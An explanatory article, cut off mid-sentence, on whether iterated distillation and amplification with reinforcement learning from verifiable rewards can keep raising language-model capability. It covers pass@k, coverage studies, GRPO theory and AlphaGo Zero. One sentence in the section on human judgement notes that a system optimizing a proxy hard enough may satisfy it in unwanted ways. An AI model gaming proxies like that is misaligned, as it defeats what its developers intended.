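# Do Base Models Limit How Far Iterated Distillation and Amplification Can Go?

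## How iterated distillation and amplification works

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal for building strong AI systems out of weaker ones by repeating two steps. In the amplification step, a developer gives a model extra resources, such as more time, more copies, search, tools, or checks on its answers, until the combined system performs better than the model alone. In the distillation step, the developer trains a new model to get the same results with fewer resources. The new model replaces the old one and the cycle begins again. AI safety researchers developed the idea in the 2010s, and later writers have applied it to language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents. It is disputed whether language models can improve themselves this way. In 2025, a group at Tsinghua University reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by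 trial and reward, made language models more reliable but did not widen the set of problems they could solve when given many attempts. Some readers concluded that reinforcement learning cannot drive the IDA cycle.

M0 is the starting model, and Amp(M0) is the same model with all the extra resources around it. Amp(M0) is slow and takes a lot of compute. Training a model M1 to reproduce its answers gives a model that needs about as little compute to run as M0 and, if the training goes well, is about as good as Amp(M0). Amplifying M1 then gives Amp(M1), distilling Amp(M1) gives M2, and so on. Distillation only trains a model to match its target, so the models keep improving only if each round of amplification adds new abilities. Amp(M1), for example, must be able to do things that Amp(M0) could not.

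A toy task from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, shows how that can happen. The model sees a fixed rule for shuffling 64 items and must say where a given item ends up after k shuffles, for k up to 64. Suppose M0 can follow an item through one shuffle. Two calls to M0, the second starting from the answer to the first, handle two shuffles. Train M1 to give the two-shuffle answer in one go, and two calls to M1 handle four. After six rounds of this the model answers for 64 shuffles at the price of a single call. (The doubling scheme is just the simplest way to split the task; any split into shorter runs would do.)

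### Reachability and obstruction

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who proposed the scheme, defined the amplification step in October 2016. He defined a policy as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and capability amplification as the problem of using one policy, A, to implement a strictly better one, A⁺. In his setting, A runs in about a second, but the process that implements A⁺ can take up to a day, run any number of copies of A, and use any other available tools, including a person thinking.

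His example is the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A can't answer this when asked directly. The person doing the amplifying therefore asks A how to quantify solubility, and learns that you measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a liter of water, and A gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person divides and replies that sugar is about six times as soluble. Every fact in that answer came from A, but the person had to supply the plan for combining them.

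Christiano also defined what many rounds can achieve. His definition starts with a class of policies that are practical to run, such as those that a ten-layer neural network can implement. A policy C is *reachable* from A if there is a chain of policies in that class, from A to C, in which each policy after the first is no better than the amplification of the one before. This allows for imperfect distillation, since M1 can fall short of Amp(M0) and still be a valid link. The definition doesn't specify which policy to choose at each step, though, and a slightly worse policy might amplify better than a slightly better one.

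The counterpart of reachability is an *obstruction*, which is a split of the class of policies into a lower part and an upper part such that no amplification of any policy in the lower part is at least as good as any policy in the upper part. A capability ceiling is an obstruction in this sense. This is a stronger claim than slow progress or a disappointing benchmark score, because no chain of amplifications, however long, leads from the lower part to the upper part.

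In an example by Christiano, a person's brain encodes a random function on strings of bits. The only way to learn the function's value for a string is to feed the person its bits, one per second, and then hear the answer. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, policies built on the function's values for inputs of length N can only amplify into more policies of the same sort, none of which gives the value for any input of length N+1. Extending the procedure by one second raises this limit by one bit. The limit therefore depends on the amplification procedure as well as the policies, so a claim that a model imposes a limit is incomplete unless it specifies the procedure.

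A deeper worry is that a loop may be limited if it consults nothing outside itself. If each round uses only a human, the human's tools and the previous round's policy, the whole sequence amounts to a vast computation that uses only the human and those tools. Christiano thought that, under mild assumptions, the sequence settles at a fixed point, and the loop can never do anything the fixed point cannot. An early critic illustrated the problem with a hypothetical Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer. A second network is trained to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, then runs on from there, and the process repeats. If the original network stops improving after some number of steps, this training only reaches the same plateau faster, because it has no outside score for measuring whether play is improving. Christiano accepted that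 amplification could not beat letting a human think for arbitrarily long, but he didn't find the objection strong because he expected humans with that much time to converge on good enough answers. Whether a language model with only itself to consult also converges on good answers is a separate empirical question.

### From human judgement to automatic checks

Christiano wanted to build AI whose behavior people could endorse. Simple goals like "win the game" are easy to train for, but nobody can write down a precise goal for good economic policy or for the security of a large computer network. Developers therefore use proxies, and a system that optimizes a proxy hard enough may satisfy it in ways nobody wanted. Amplification was meant to avoid the need for a precise definition of "good" by using a procedure, with a human in charge, that improves the AI's policy.

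In the 2018 version, a human H works with several copies of the current model X. H receives a question, asks X useful subquestions one at a time, and then writes a final answer. To save human time, a second model learns to predict H's subquestions and final answers, and takes over most of H's role. X then trains on the resulting questions and answers. At the start, X answers at random, so H does all the work. X first learns to answer the questions H can answer alone. This makes X a slightly useful assistant, so H can answer slightly harder questions, and the answers X trains on improve as X does.

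Christiano and colleagues tested this on five algorithmic tasks, including the shuffling problem and finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes. The model learned them almost as quickly as a comparison model trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas the comparison model needed tens of millions of labelled examples. These results show that the loop can run stably without an answer key. A major limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that a hand-coded algorithm took the human's place, so somebody already knew how to split every task. The experiments leave open whether people can split messy real problems.

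In a plain-language account of the method, OpenAI, where the three authors did the work, compared it with expert iteration, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Expert iteration follows the same pattern, in which search improves on the network's moves and the network learns the improved moves. But a game of Go has a winner, so expert iteration reinforces a training signal that exists from the start, while Christiano's loop has to build its signal from the human's decisions, round by round.

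Later writers kept the loop of amplification and distillation but mostly removed the human from it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considered what happens if developers use far more computation to run models during training, and named "recursive self-improvement via iterated distillation and amplification" as one end of the range of outcomes. Two months later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) borrowed Ord's diagram of the loop for a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In that scenario, IDA is one of two breakthroughs in March 2027, and it produces a superhuman programmer called Agent-3.

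In the scenario, amplification means letting the model think for longer, giving it tools, having it consult other copies, and, on tasks with a checkable result, sampling many attempts and keeping the best. Distillation means using reinforcement learning to train the model to reach in a single step what it previously reached only after long thought. Early versions of this loop had already worked for years on mathematics and coding, according to the scenario, because the methods for amplifying a model often rely on some source of ground truth. In the scenario's 2027, models become good enough at judging subjective work for the loop to spread to other tasks. That last part is a forecast unsupported by any experiment, while the rest fairly closely describes what laboratories were already doing in 2025.

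The name "iterated distillation and amplification" now refers to two projects. Christiano wanted to know whether the loop preserves human intentions as capability grows. The argument about base models concerns only whether capability grows, which depends heavily on the kind of amplification the loop uses.

### Three kinds of amplification

*Selecting among attempts* is the simplest kind. The model tries the same problem k times, and a verifier, meaning whatever decides whether an attempt is correct, picks one that passes. This is best-of-k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured it on 164 hand-written programming problems with a model from OpenAI's Codex family. One attempt per problem solved 37.7% of them. With 100 attempts per problem, picking the one to which the model itself gave the highest average probability per token (a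 token is a word or fragment of a word) raised the figure to 44.5%. Picking one that passed the unit tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare its output with the right one, raised it to 77.5%. The pool of attempts was the same in the last two cases, so the verifier accounts for the whole 33-point gap. (The unit tests also did the grading, so 77.5% is what a perfect judge would get from those samples.)

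Selection can only keep attempts that the model made. If the model solves a problem once in 20 tries, keeping only the correct attempts makes each one's share of the pool 20 times as large, but a solution that the model had no chance of producing is still absent.

*Decomposition and search*, by contrast, can produce a result that no single attempt would have contained. The salt question is an example of decomposition. So is the shuffling task, in which a model that can handle only single shuffles becomes part of a larger system that can handle two. An example of search is tree search in a board game, in which the program looks several moves ahead, evaluates the positions it finds, and uses the results to choose its current move. This kind of amplification is limited by how well the task is split and how well each piece is done. Someone who has never learned calculus and has one day to work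 may be of no use in writing a textbook on general relativity, however many copies of that person take part. Christiano regarded cases like this as hard for his own scheme.

*Bringing in information from outside* covers web searches, the results of running a program, laboratory measurements and human advice. A model that lacks a fact and cannot derive it needs a source like these, because more attempts will at best produce a guess and dividing the work more cleverly won't supply the fact.

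These types of amplification overlap. A long chain of reasoning within one attempt often splits the problem into parts, so "thinking for longer" can be decomposition even if nobody designed it that way. An answer key is also outside information, though it provides only one bit per attempt, right or wrong. The type of amplification matters because a ceiling on best-of-k is not by itself evidence about a loop that uses search or tools.

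### Base models and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. This stage, pretraining, gives it most of its knowledge, and people usually call the result a *base model*. In arguments about reinforcement learning, the term more loosely means the model as it was before the reinforcement learning under study. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the Tsinghua study, compared reinforcement-trained models with purely pretrained ones in mathematics. For code and questions about images, the starting models had already learned to follow instructions, since training from a purely pretrained model tends to be unstable for these tasks.

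*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts and rewards those that an automatic check finds correct. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots had used a reward model, a second network that learned to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward if the answer is right and zero otherwise. For school mathematics, the function compares the final number in the response with the answer key. For instructions with a checkable constraint, it tests whether the response meets it. Roughly 30,000 prompts had such checks.

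For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity that training pushes up is, on average over the model's own responses,

$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right]$$

where v is the reward from the check, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two models' output probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. This part of the formula ties the trained model to its starting point on purpose. Not every RLVR method uses it, but where one does, some of any apparent ceiling could come from the leash and not from the base model's limits.

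The first gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) were small. In *Tulu 3*, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model's stayed at 93.5%. In a side experiment more directly relevant to base models, a weaker starting model could reach the same reward on the training problems as a stronger one, but it had to move further from where it began, and the stronger start usually did better on held-out test problems. Within about a year, RLVR had become central to the field. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called it the "de facto new major stage" of training that emerged in 2025.

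RLVR fits the IDA template. The model makes a batch of attempts and the check sorts them, which is selection. The training step then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, which is distillation. Both steps happen thousands of times in one run. A simpler family of methods keeps the two steps separate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this family as distillation in which the teacher and student are the same model, and gives the example of STaR, a method from 2022. STaR has a model write out its reasoning, keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer, trains the model on it and repeats the process. This kind of training works best when answers are easy to check, which is why nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and code.

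Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, modelled each round as ordinary training on the attempts that passed the check. They found a feedback loop in which a better model gets more of its attempts accepted, so the next round has more data to learn from. They also predict that the improvement eventually saturates. They give conditions, including one on how good the model is to begin with, under which moving from easy problems to hard ones has better guarantees than training on a fixed mixture. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, notes similar early results, in simplified settings, on statistical barriers that depend on the base model. It lists as an open question when right-or-wrong feedback is enough and when a learner needs richer feedback.

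### Measuring reach with pass@k

The standard measure for comparing the range of problems two models can solve is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. At k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy, which depends on how reliably a model succeeds. At large k, it measures *coverage*, the share of problems a model can solve at least once in k attempts, even if most attempts fail.

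Sampling exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead sampled a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and asked how often a random choice of k from the n would include a correct attempt. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k attempts and C(n−c,k) ways to choose only wrong ones, so the estimate for one problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

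and the benchmark score is the average over problems. Take 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts and 56 ways to choose five wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 20% and compute 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 67%. The shortcut is biased. The curve 1 − (1−p)^k flattens as p rises, so when chance makes p look too high the result gains less than it loses when chance makes p look too low, and on average the shortcut comes out under the true value.

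Pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model solves half the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other half, while another solves every problem 10% of the time. On a single attempt, the first scores 45% and the second 10%. With 100 attempts per problem, the first scores 50% and the second above 99.9%. Training that turned the second model into the first would look like a large improvement on any ordinary benchmark. Training that only raises the probability of solutions the model could already sample, without changing coverage, is usually called *sharpening*. The change in this example is worse than sharpening because the model can no longer solve half the problems.

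The measure can mislead. It depends on how the model samples. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that a low temperature, which keeps the model close to its most likely words, was best for pass@1, while a much higher one was best for pass@100, because varied attempts help when only one needs to succeed. In mathematics, a model can also reach the right number through wrong reasoning, and a large k gives it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues point out that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so coverage means little without a stated limit on attempts, such as the 128 and 1,024 they used.

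They preferred pass@k to a real best-of-k system because they wanted to know what the model could produce, and a real system can sample a correct answer and then fail to choose it. With a perfect verifier, pass@k for M0 equals the score of Amp(M0) when amplification means best-of-k. Ideal distillation would then produce an M1 that scores as well in one attempt as M0 did in k. If M1, given k attempts of its own, solves only the problems that M0 solved with k, Amp(M1) is no better than Amp(M0), and improvement stops after one round.

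## The argument that reinforcement learning cannot drive the loop, and the reply

Some readers of the Tsinghua study concluded that reinforcement learning would give language models only one useful round. The argument appeared in April 2025 on an online forum where AI safety researchers and amateurs discuss new papers. Someone had objected to the study's emphasis on many attempts, arguing that first-try accuracy is what matters because most real tasks have no easy check, and that it also looks like good reasoning. A commenter agreed that first-try accuracy mattered for the performance of current models, but wrote that RLVR "doesn't actually do real amplification" and so cannot feed an IDA loop. The commenter concluded that people who expected such a loop to bring powerful AI soon should push their forecasts back.

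The same commenter soon weakened the claim. The study's language models had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in which reinforcement learning had produced its most dramatic gains, such as DeepSeek's R1. Some researchers had claimed that the benefit appears only above a certain size. The commenter had expected developers to let reasoning models work out how to carry out a task and then train an agent on the best sequences of actions. The commenter still thought this plan looked less promising if the actions required skills that the training data never contained.

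Another commenter suggested that training of this kind might be limited to about what the base model can do in 400 attempts, whereas the game-playing system AlphaZero seemed to have no such limit. By that estimate, if a base model can't do some crucial task reliably with 400 attempts, reinforcement learning wouldn't make it reliable either.

This estimate comes from comparing the pass@k curves of the trained model and the base model. The trained model scores higher for small k and the base model scores higher for large k, with the curves crossing at a value k\*. Extra attempts never lower pass@k, so the trained model's single-attempt accuracy can't exceed its pass@k\*, which equals the base model's. The commenter noted that in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the crossing point for a given task hardly moved when the training algorithm or the length of training changed. If it never moves,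 further training can't raise single-attempt accuracy above the base model's pass@k\*. The bound on single-attempt accuracy holds for any one trained model, but the forecast about further training is less certain because it extrapolates from runs of a few hundred steps.

Other readers thought that released models had already refuted this. On competition programming problems, OpenAI's o3 with 50 submissions beat its predecessor o1 with 10,000. But o3 probably started from a better base model, perhaps one trained partly on o1's output, and if so, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. One commenter tried a rough check using data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, in human working time. Between GPT-4 and o1, the length rose from 5 to 39 minutes with one attempt, a factor of 7.8, and from 24 to 151 minutes with eight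 attempts, a factor of 6.3. Most of the gain therefore remained with eight attempts. This is weak evidence, because the two models may also differ in their pretraining and because eight attempts is far short of 400.

### The argument in steps

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. An IDA loop keeps improving only if each round of amplification reaches further than the last, so Amp(M1) must solve problems that Amp(M0) cannot.
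2. In RLVR, amplification consists of sampling attempts and checking them. Amp(M0) can solve only those problems for which M0 produces a correct attempt within its budget of k.
3. RLVR makes attempts that passed the check more likely. It gives M1 no solutions that M0 could not already sample.
4. With k attempts, M1 therefore solves no more problems than M0 did, and it solves fewer if training has narrowed its range of attempts.
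5. So Amp(M1) is no better than Amp(M0), and the loop stops after one round.

By definition, the loop requires amplification to keep reaching further. Describing amplification as sampling and checking is accurate for plain RLVR but not for a loop that uses search or tools. The claim that training adds no new solutions is empirical, and its supporters cite the Tsinghua study as evidence.

Even if that claim is true, the conclusion about k attempts does not follow. Suppose M0 solves a problem once in 10,000 tries. With 256 attempts, it succeeds 2.5% of the time. If practice on other problems raises the rate to once in 100, M1 succeeds 92% of the time with the same 256 attempts. M0 could have sampled any solution that M1 finds, yet Amp(M1) usually solves the problem while Amp(M0) almost always fails. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, that training helps only with problems M0 could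 already solve within roughly k attempts. The estimate of 400 attempts is such a premise.

### Comparing Amp(M1) with Amp(M0)

*AI 2027* describes a version of IDA in which reinforcement learning is the distillation step and other methods do the amplification. This scheme could still work if RLVR did no amplification itself, because distillation only has to preserve enough of the gains from amplification.

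The fair test is therefore whether Amp(M1) beats Amp(M0) on the same problems, with the same verifier and the same number of attempts. Comparing M1 with Amp(M0) would be a mistake, because M1 can fall well short of Amp(M0) while the loop is growing and can equal it when the loop is about to stop.

A made-up set of 100 problems shows how the comparisons can give different results. On each attempt, M0 solves each of 40 problems with probability 0.5 and each of another 30 with probability 0.01, and it never solves the last 30. Amplification is best-of-256 with a perfect verifier, so the amplified model's score is pass@256. The table shows M0 and three models that training might produce from it.

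| Model | Chance on the 40 | Chance on the 30 rarely solved | Chance on the 30 unsolved | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 20.3% | 67.7% |
| M1, narrowed | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0 | 38.0% | 46.8% |
| M1, sharpened | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| M1, widened | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.01 on ten of them | 53.1% | 79.2% |

The narrowed model has nearly doubled its ordinary accuracy, but the loop has made the amplified results worse, because 256 attempts now solve about 47 problems, down from 68. M0 overtakes the narrowed model at only five attempts.

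The sharpened and widened models score almost the same on one attempt, at 53.0% and 53.1%, but the sharpened model has reached its limit of 70 problems, and more rounds will not raise it. The widened model solves about 79 when amplified, including some that M0 never solved, so the next round has new correct answers to train on. If that round raised the success rate per attempt to 0.5 on the ten newly solvable problems and to 0.01 on ten more, pass@256 would rise to about 89%. Both models score below Amp(M0)'s 67.7% on one attempt, so comparing M1 with Amp(M0) would wrongly put them in the same class.

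Assuming that distillation loses nothing leads to the opposite error. If M1 solved the 40 problems every time and the 30 rarely solved ones with probability 0.92, it would match Amp(M0) on a single attempt. Another round of best-of-256 would then add only two points, and the loop would stop.

The loop keeps growing instead of stopping only because the success rate on ten problems rises from 0 to 0.01. Selection can't cause that rise directly, because there are no correct attempts at those problems to select. The rise would have to come from transfer, where practice on problems M0 rarely solves teaches M1 a method that occasionally works on problems M0 never solved. This transfer is an assumption in the arithmetic, and an experiment would have to show that it happens.

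Several commenters thought the Tsinghua study had not separated two possible explanations for a lower pass@256. Training might teach the model nothing new, or it might teach the model better ways to reason while making its attempts more alike, so that 256 of them explore less than 256 attempts by the base model. In the second case, the trained model could be the better starting point for learning a hard new task even though it scores lower at large k. One commenter suggested having the base model generate many solutions and the reasoning model pick the promising ones for training. That would keep the base model's variety in the loop but require running two models.

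### How reliable steps compound

The most influential reply concerns long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, M0 gets each step right half the time, and any error ruins the result. M0 completes the task with probability 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million tries. Best-of-256 on the whole task still succeeds only about once in 4,000 runs.

Amplifying each step separately with eight attempts produces at least one correct attempt with probability 1 − 0.5⁸ = 255/256, or 99.6%. If M1 learns to take each step that reliably in a single attempt, it completes the whole 20-step task with probability (255/256)²⁰, or about 92%. M0 already took every kind of step that M1 takes at least half the time, but M1 usually completes a task that was practically impossible for M0. One reader of the Tsinghua study thought this point alone was enough reason not to change any forecast in response to the study.

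The calculation makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that every step is checked, whereas RLVR usually checks only the final answer. A model that gets the final answer right once in a million tries will almost never earn a reward. A developer could get around this by training on short tasks first, if short versions with checkable answers exist. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If a misconception makes M0 fail a step on all eight attempts, the extra attempts don't help. M0 must also have some chance of getting each step right, because one impossible step makes the whole task impossible. Finally, distillation must lose very little accuracy. If M1 gets each step right 95% of the time instead of 99.6%, it finishes only 36% of 20-step tasks.

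Problem length also affects where pass@k curves cross. A commenter imagined a base model that adds five-digit numbers correctly 35% of the time and a trained model that does so 99.98% of the time. Even if extra attempts never help the trained model, the base model needs about 20 attempts to match it on a single sum. If each problem instead requires ten correct sums, the same base model succeeds about once in 36,000 tries and needs some 225,000 attempts to match the trained model. A crossing point measured on short problems is therefore a poor guide to long ones, and a ceiling "at about 400 attempts" is meaningful only if the kind of task is specified.

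A skeptic replied that the crossing for a given task seemed to depend little on how much a model had been trained. If so, training wouldn't produce the 99.98% model unless the base model already scored that high at the crossing. The skeptic accepted that reliable steps would compound, but denied that RLVR could make the steps that reliable.

Another skeptic also accepted the compounding, but argued that the loop still has a ceiling, even if it is exponentially higher. Extending the 20-step example shows why. M1, which fails one step in 256, completes a 400-step task about 21% of the time, while M0's chance is around one in 10¹²⁰. Distilling best-of-8 at each step again, under the same assumptions, produces M2, which fails about one step in 2⁶⁴ and so can complete tasks of any practical length. A third round has nothing left to improve. The two rounds extend the length of task the loop can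 handle almost without limit, but they add no new kind of step.

The skeptic and an opponent disagreed about whether such a ceiling would matter. The skeptic doubted that abilities "exponentially beyond" those of a base model would be very impressive. The opponent thought that everything a base model can sometimes do is already impressive, and that making all of it reliable would be a large change. Their underlying disagreement is about how much hard intellectual work consists of moves that models already make occasionally. A long proof built from standard moves would fall under the ceiling, but it is much less clear that inventing the concept on which a new field of mathematics depends is a sequence of such moves.

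### What the base model "could" produce

The premise that RLVR adds no new solutions relies on an unclear notion of what the base model can already produce. A language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, which never returns exactly zero, so every finite text has some probability. A base model can therefore already produce any proof short enough to fit in its output, but so can a program that types at random. If "could already sample" means "with any probability above zero", the premise is true of every training method and has no bearing on IDA.

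One commenter tried to defend the premise by distinguishing a network from the algorithm it has learned. A network trained to work as a calculator assigns some tiny probability to the word "duck" after "2 + 2 =". The calculating algorithm would never produce that answer, so a network that does so is no longer calculating. Forcing a present-day model to output a correct resolution of the P versus NP problem, a famous open question in computer science, would be the same sort of accident. On this view, pretraining creates the algorithm and reinforcement learning only tunes it, so it can bring out unlikely thoughts but not ones that the algorithm can't produce.

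This is a real hypothesis about how the networks work, but pass@k can't test it, because a base model could win at large k simply by making more varied attempts. The hypothesis also has to account for how the model changes during training. Each update makes successful reasoning more likely, and the next batch of attempts comes from the updated model. Reasoning that was very unlikely at the start can become uncommon after some updates and common after more. Over a long run, the opponent argued, a model could come to produce things that the original algorithm was unlikely to produce and that the original network could produce only in principle.

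In a small test, the opponent took a short program written by OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and looked up the probability that the base version of GPT-4 assigned to each token. The average log-probability was −0.90 per token, against −1.87 for text that the base model had generated at random from the same question. By this measure, the stronger model's answer was not unusual for the weaker one. The average can mislead, though. Another commenter pointed out that a model can make its text more predictable just by restating the question. And even at −0.90 per token, the probability of one particular 300-token answer is about 10⁻¹¹⁷. The base model would almost certainly never write that exact answer, but it might well write one of the many other correct ones, so the relevant figure is the combined probability of all the correct answers.

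Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, built a definition on that combined probability. For a question x, let s(x) be the probability that a single response passes the check, under stated sampling settings. A question is accessible to the model at resolution ε if

$$s(x) > \epsilon$$

where ε is a small positive number. With n attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s(x))ⁿ, so a test with n attempts will usually miss questions whose s(x) is far below 1/n. Under this definition, a solution can become newly accessible without its probability ever having been zero. It only has to rise past the threshold. The skeptical premise then becomes testable: for a given budget of attempts, does training move more questions above the threshold or below it?

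Wu and colleagues recorded which questions each model solved at least once before and after reinforcement learning. This comes close to comparing Amp(M1) with Amp(M0) directly for best-of-n. They made six comparisons, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and from about a thousand to several thousand attempts on most questions. The trained models could still solve 93% to 99% of the questions that their starting models solved. Newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the trained models' successes. Every trained model lost more questions than it gained, and one with 1.5 billion parameters lost 175 and gained 48.

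Individual tasks showed the same patterns as the rows of the 100-problem table. On a hard graph-coloring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting and trained models both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts, so the gain was pure sharpening. On a leg-counting task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the trained model only 30%.

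Some of this turnover must be luck, because a question near the threshold can fall on either side from one test to the next. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains. The result supports the skeptics for these models and for best-of-n, with two qualifications. First, the 48 gains are still useful in a loop that keeps its old models, since sampling from both the starting and the trained model covers more than sampling from either alone (though it also takes twice as many attempts). Second, when the researchers gave one base model ordinary supervised training on the same dataset, its coverage held steady or grew on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning caused a net loss on four. That base model was able to learn more, so at least part of the limit came from the training method.

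### How far training raises the odds

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived how a problem's success probability changes under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. When the model solves a question with probability p, a correct answer scores √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one scores −√(p/(1−p)). A correct answer therefore scores higher when success is rarer, about 10 at p = 0.01 compared with 1 at p = 0.5.

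Let p_ref be the probability of success under the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting model from which the penalty β discourages drift. If pₙ is the probability after n updates, Mroueh's result, rewritten in terms of odds, is

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

where ε is here a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The new odds are the starting odds times a factor greater than one. Under some conditions on β, repeated updates settle at a fixed point, a value of p that another update leaves unchanged. Mroueh proved that any fixed point lies above p_ref as long as p_ref is strictly between 0 and 1. If p_ref is 0, the odds are zero, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

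The success rate after training depends heavily on β. For a problem that the starting model solves 1% of the time, a single idealized update with β = 1 raises the rate above 99%, while with β = 5 it settles at about 3.1%. A ceiling that low is caused by the penalty, not by anything the base model lacks.

A new round of IDA would loosen the penalty. Mroueh's formula keeps the reference model fixed, but if the trained model becomes the reference for the next round, the same formula with β = 5 raises the probability of solving the problem from 3.1% to about 6.7%. Each further round multiplies the odds by at least 1.5, so in this idealized setting sampling gains accumulate, and enough rounds will bring the probability close to 1 for any problem where it doesn't start at exactly zero.

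Small success probabilities are much harder to raise in real training than the formula suggests, because training has to find correct answers by sampling. In Mroueh's experiment, each group had 16 answers. If a model solves a problem once in a million tries, about one group in 62,500 contains a correct answer. In every other group, all the answers are wrong, so each answer's reward equals the group average and the model learns nothing from the question. Ordinary RLVR is therefore close to useless on a one-in-a-million problem, even though the formula predicts that the model would come to solve it almost every time.

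The experiment trained a small model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Average success on the 1,319 test questions, measured with 50 attempts at each, rose from 21% to 37.5%. Mroueh also followed a few individual questions and reported that success rates starting at zero hardly changed, as the theory predicts. But 50 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 6%, so the true rates on those questions may have been above zero.

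The theory has another gap that matters more for IDA. It treats every question separately, as if the model could adjust its answers to one without affecting its answers to any other. Transfer between questions can't occur in the formula, and transfer is exactly what the growing row of the 100-problem table requires. It does occur in the experiment: the test questions were not the ones the model trained on, so the whole rise from 21% to 37.5% came from practice on other problems. That shows transfer to questions of a similar kind. It leaves open whether practice can bring a problem up from a real zero. (The analysis also leaves out clipping, the limit that standard GRPO places on how much one update can gain by changing the probability of an answer.)

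### Limits of models, of people and of reasoning

A later forum post started from a different puzzle, which is that AI companies still rely mainly on RLVR, rather than on having models reason in the way Christiano proposed, even though language models have learned from nearly everything people have written. The writer took this to mean that amplification could not raise current models to arbitrary levels of capability, and asked why. The limit could come from the design or training of language models. It could come from human reasoning, in which case even Christiano's ideal version, where a person consults copies of themselves who can consult further copies, would never have worked. Or perhaps no reasoner of any kind can become arbitrarily capable just by repeating its own reasoning.

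One reply was that language models do have a fixable weakness, but that even the ideal version with human copies would be limited, because reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. More thought can extract everything the available evidence implies, but no more. Well before that point, measuring something often takes far less computation than deducing it. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors in the initial measurements grow until they make the forecast useless, so even a perfect reasoner with a finite set of readings can't predict far ahead.

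The same respondent conceded that thinking longer does help. Much of what RLVR achieves comes from letting a model work on a problem for a long time and then training it to reach the answer faster, which is distillation in the original sense. Another participant answered that this only works if the model already has some idea of which lines of thought are worth pursuing, because the number of possible ones is enormous. This participant thought the mathematics and code on the internet, with all their checkable examples, might teach that judgement to a human level and somewhat beyond, but expected the gains to run out.

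Missing evidence would explain a ceiling in some subjects far better than in others. Predicting how a new drug behaves in the body may require laboratory experiments, but proving a theorem requires no measurements, because everything relevant follows from the axioms and definitions. If self-training on mathematics stalls, the cause must be the model, its search method or its training.

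## AlphaGo Zero: a loop that reached superhuman play

In at least one domain, the board game Go, a loop of amplification and distillation has gone far beyond its starting point. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, began with random moves, learned only from games against itself, and became stronger than any human player. It uses tree search as its amplifier, and the results in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) directly measure whether Amp(M1) beats Amp(M0).

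### One cycle of training

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a board position and the last few moves, the network returns a probability p for every possible next move and a value v, which estimates the current player's chance of winning.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to a running average for each move along the line. At every position s on the way, the simulation picks the move a with the highest

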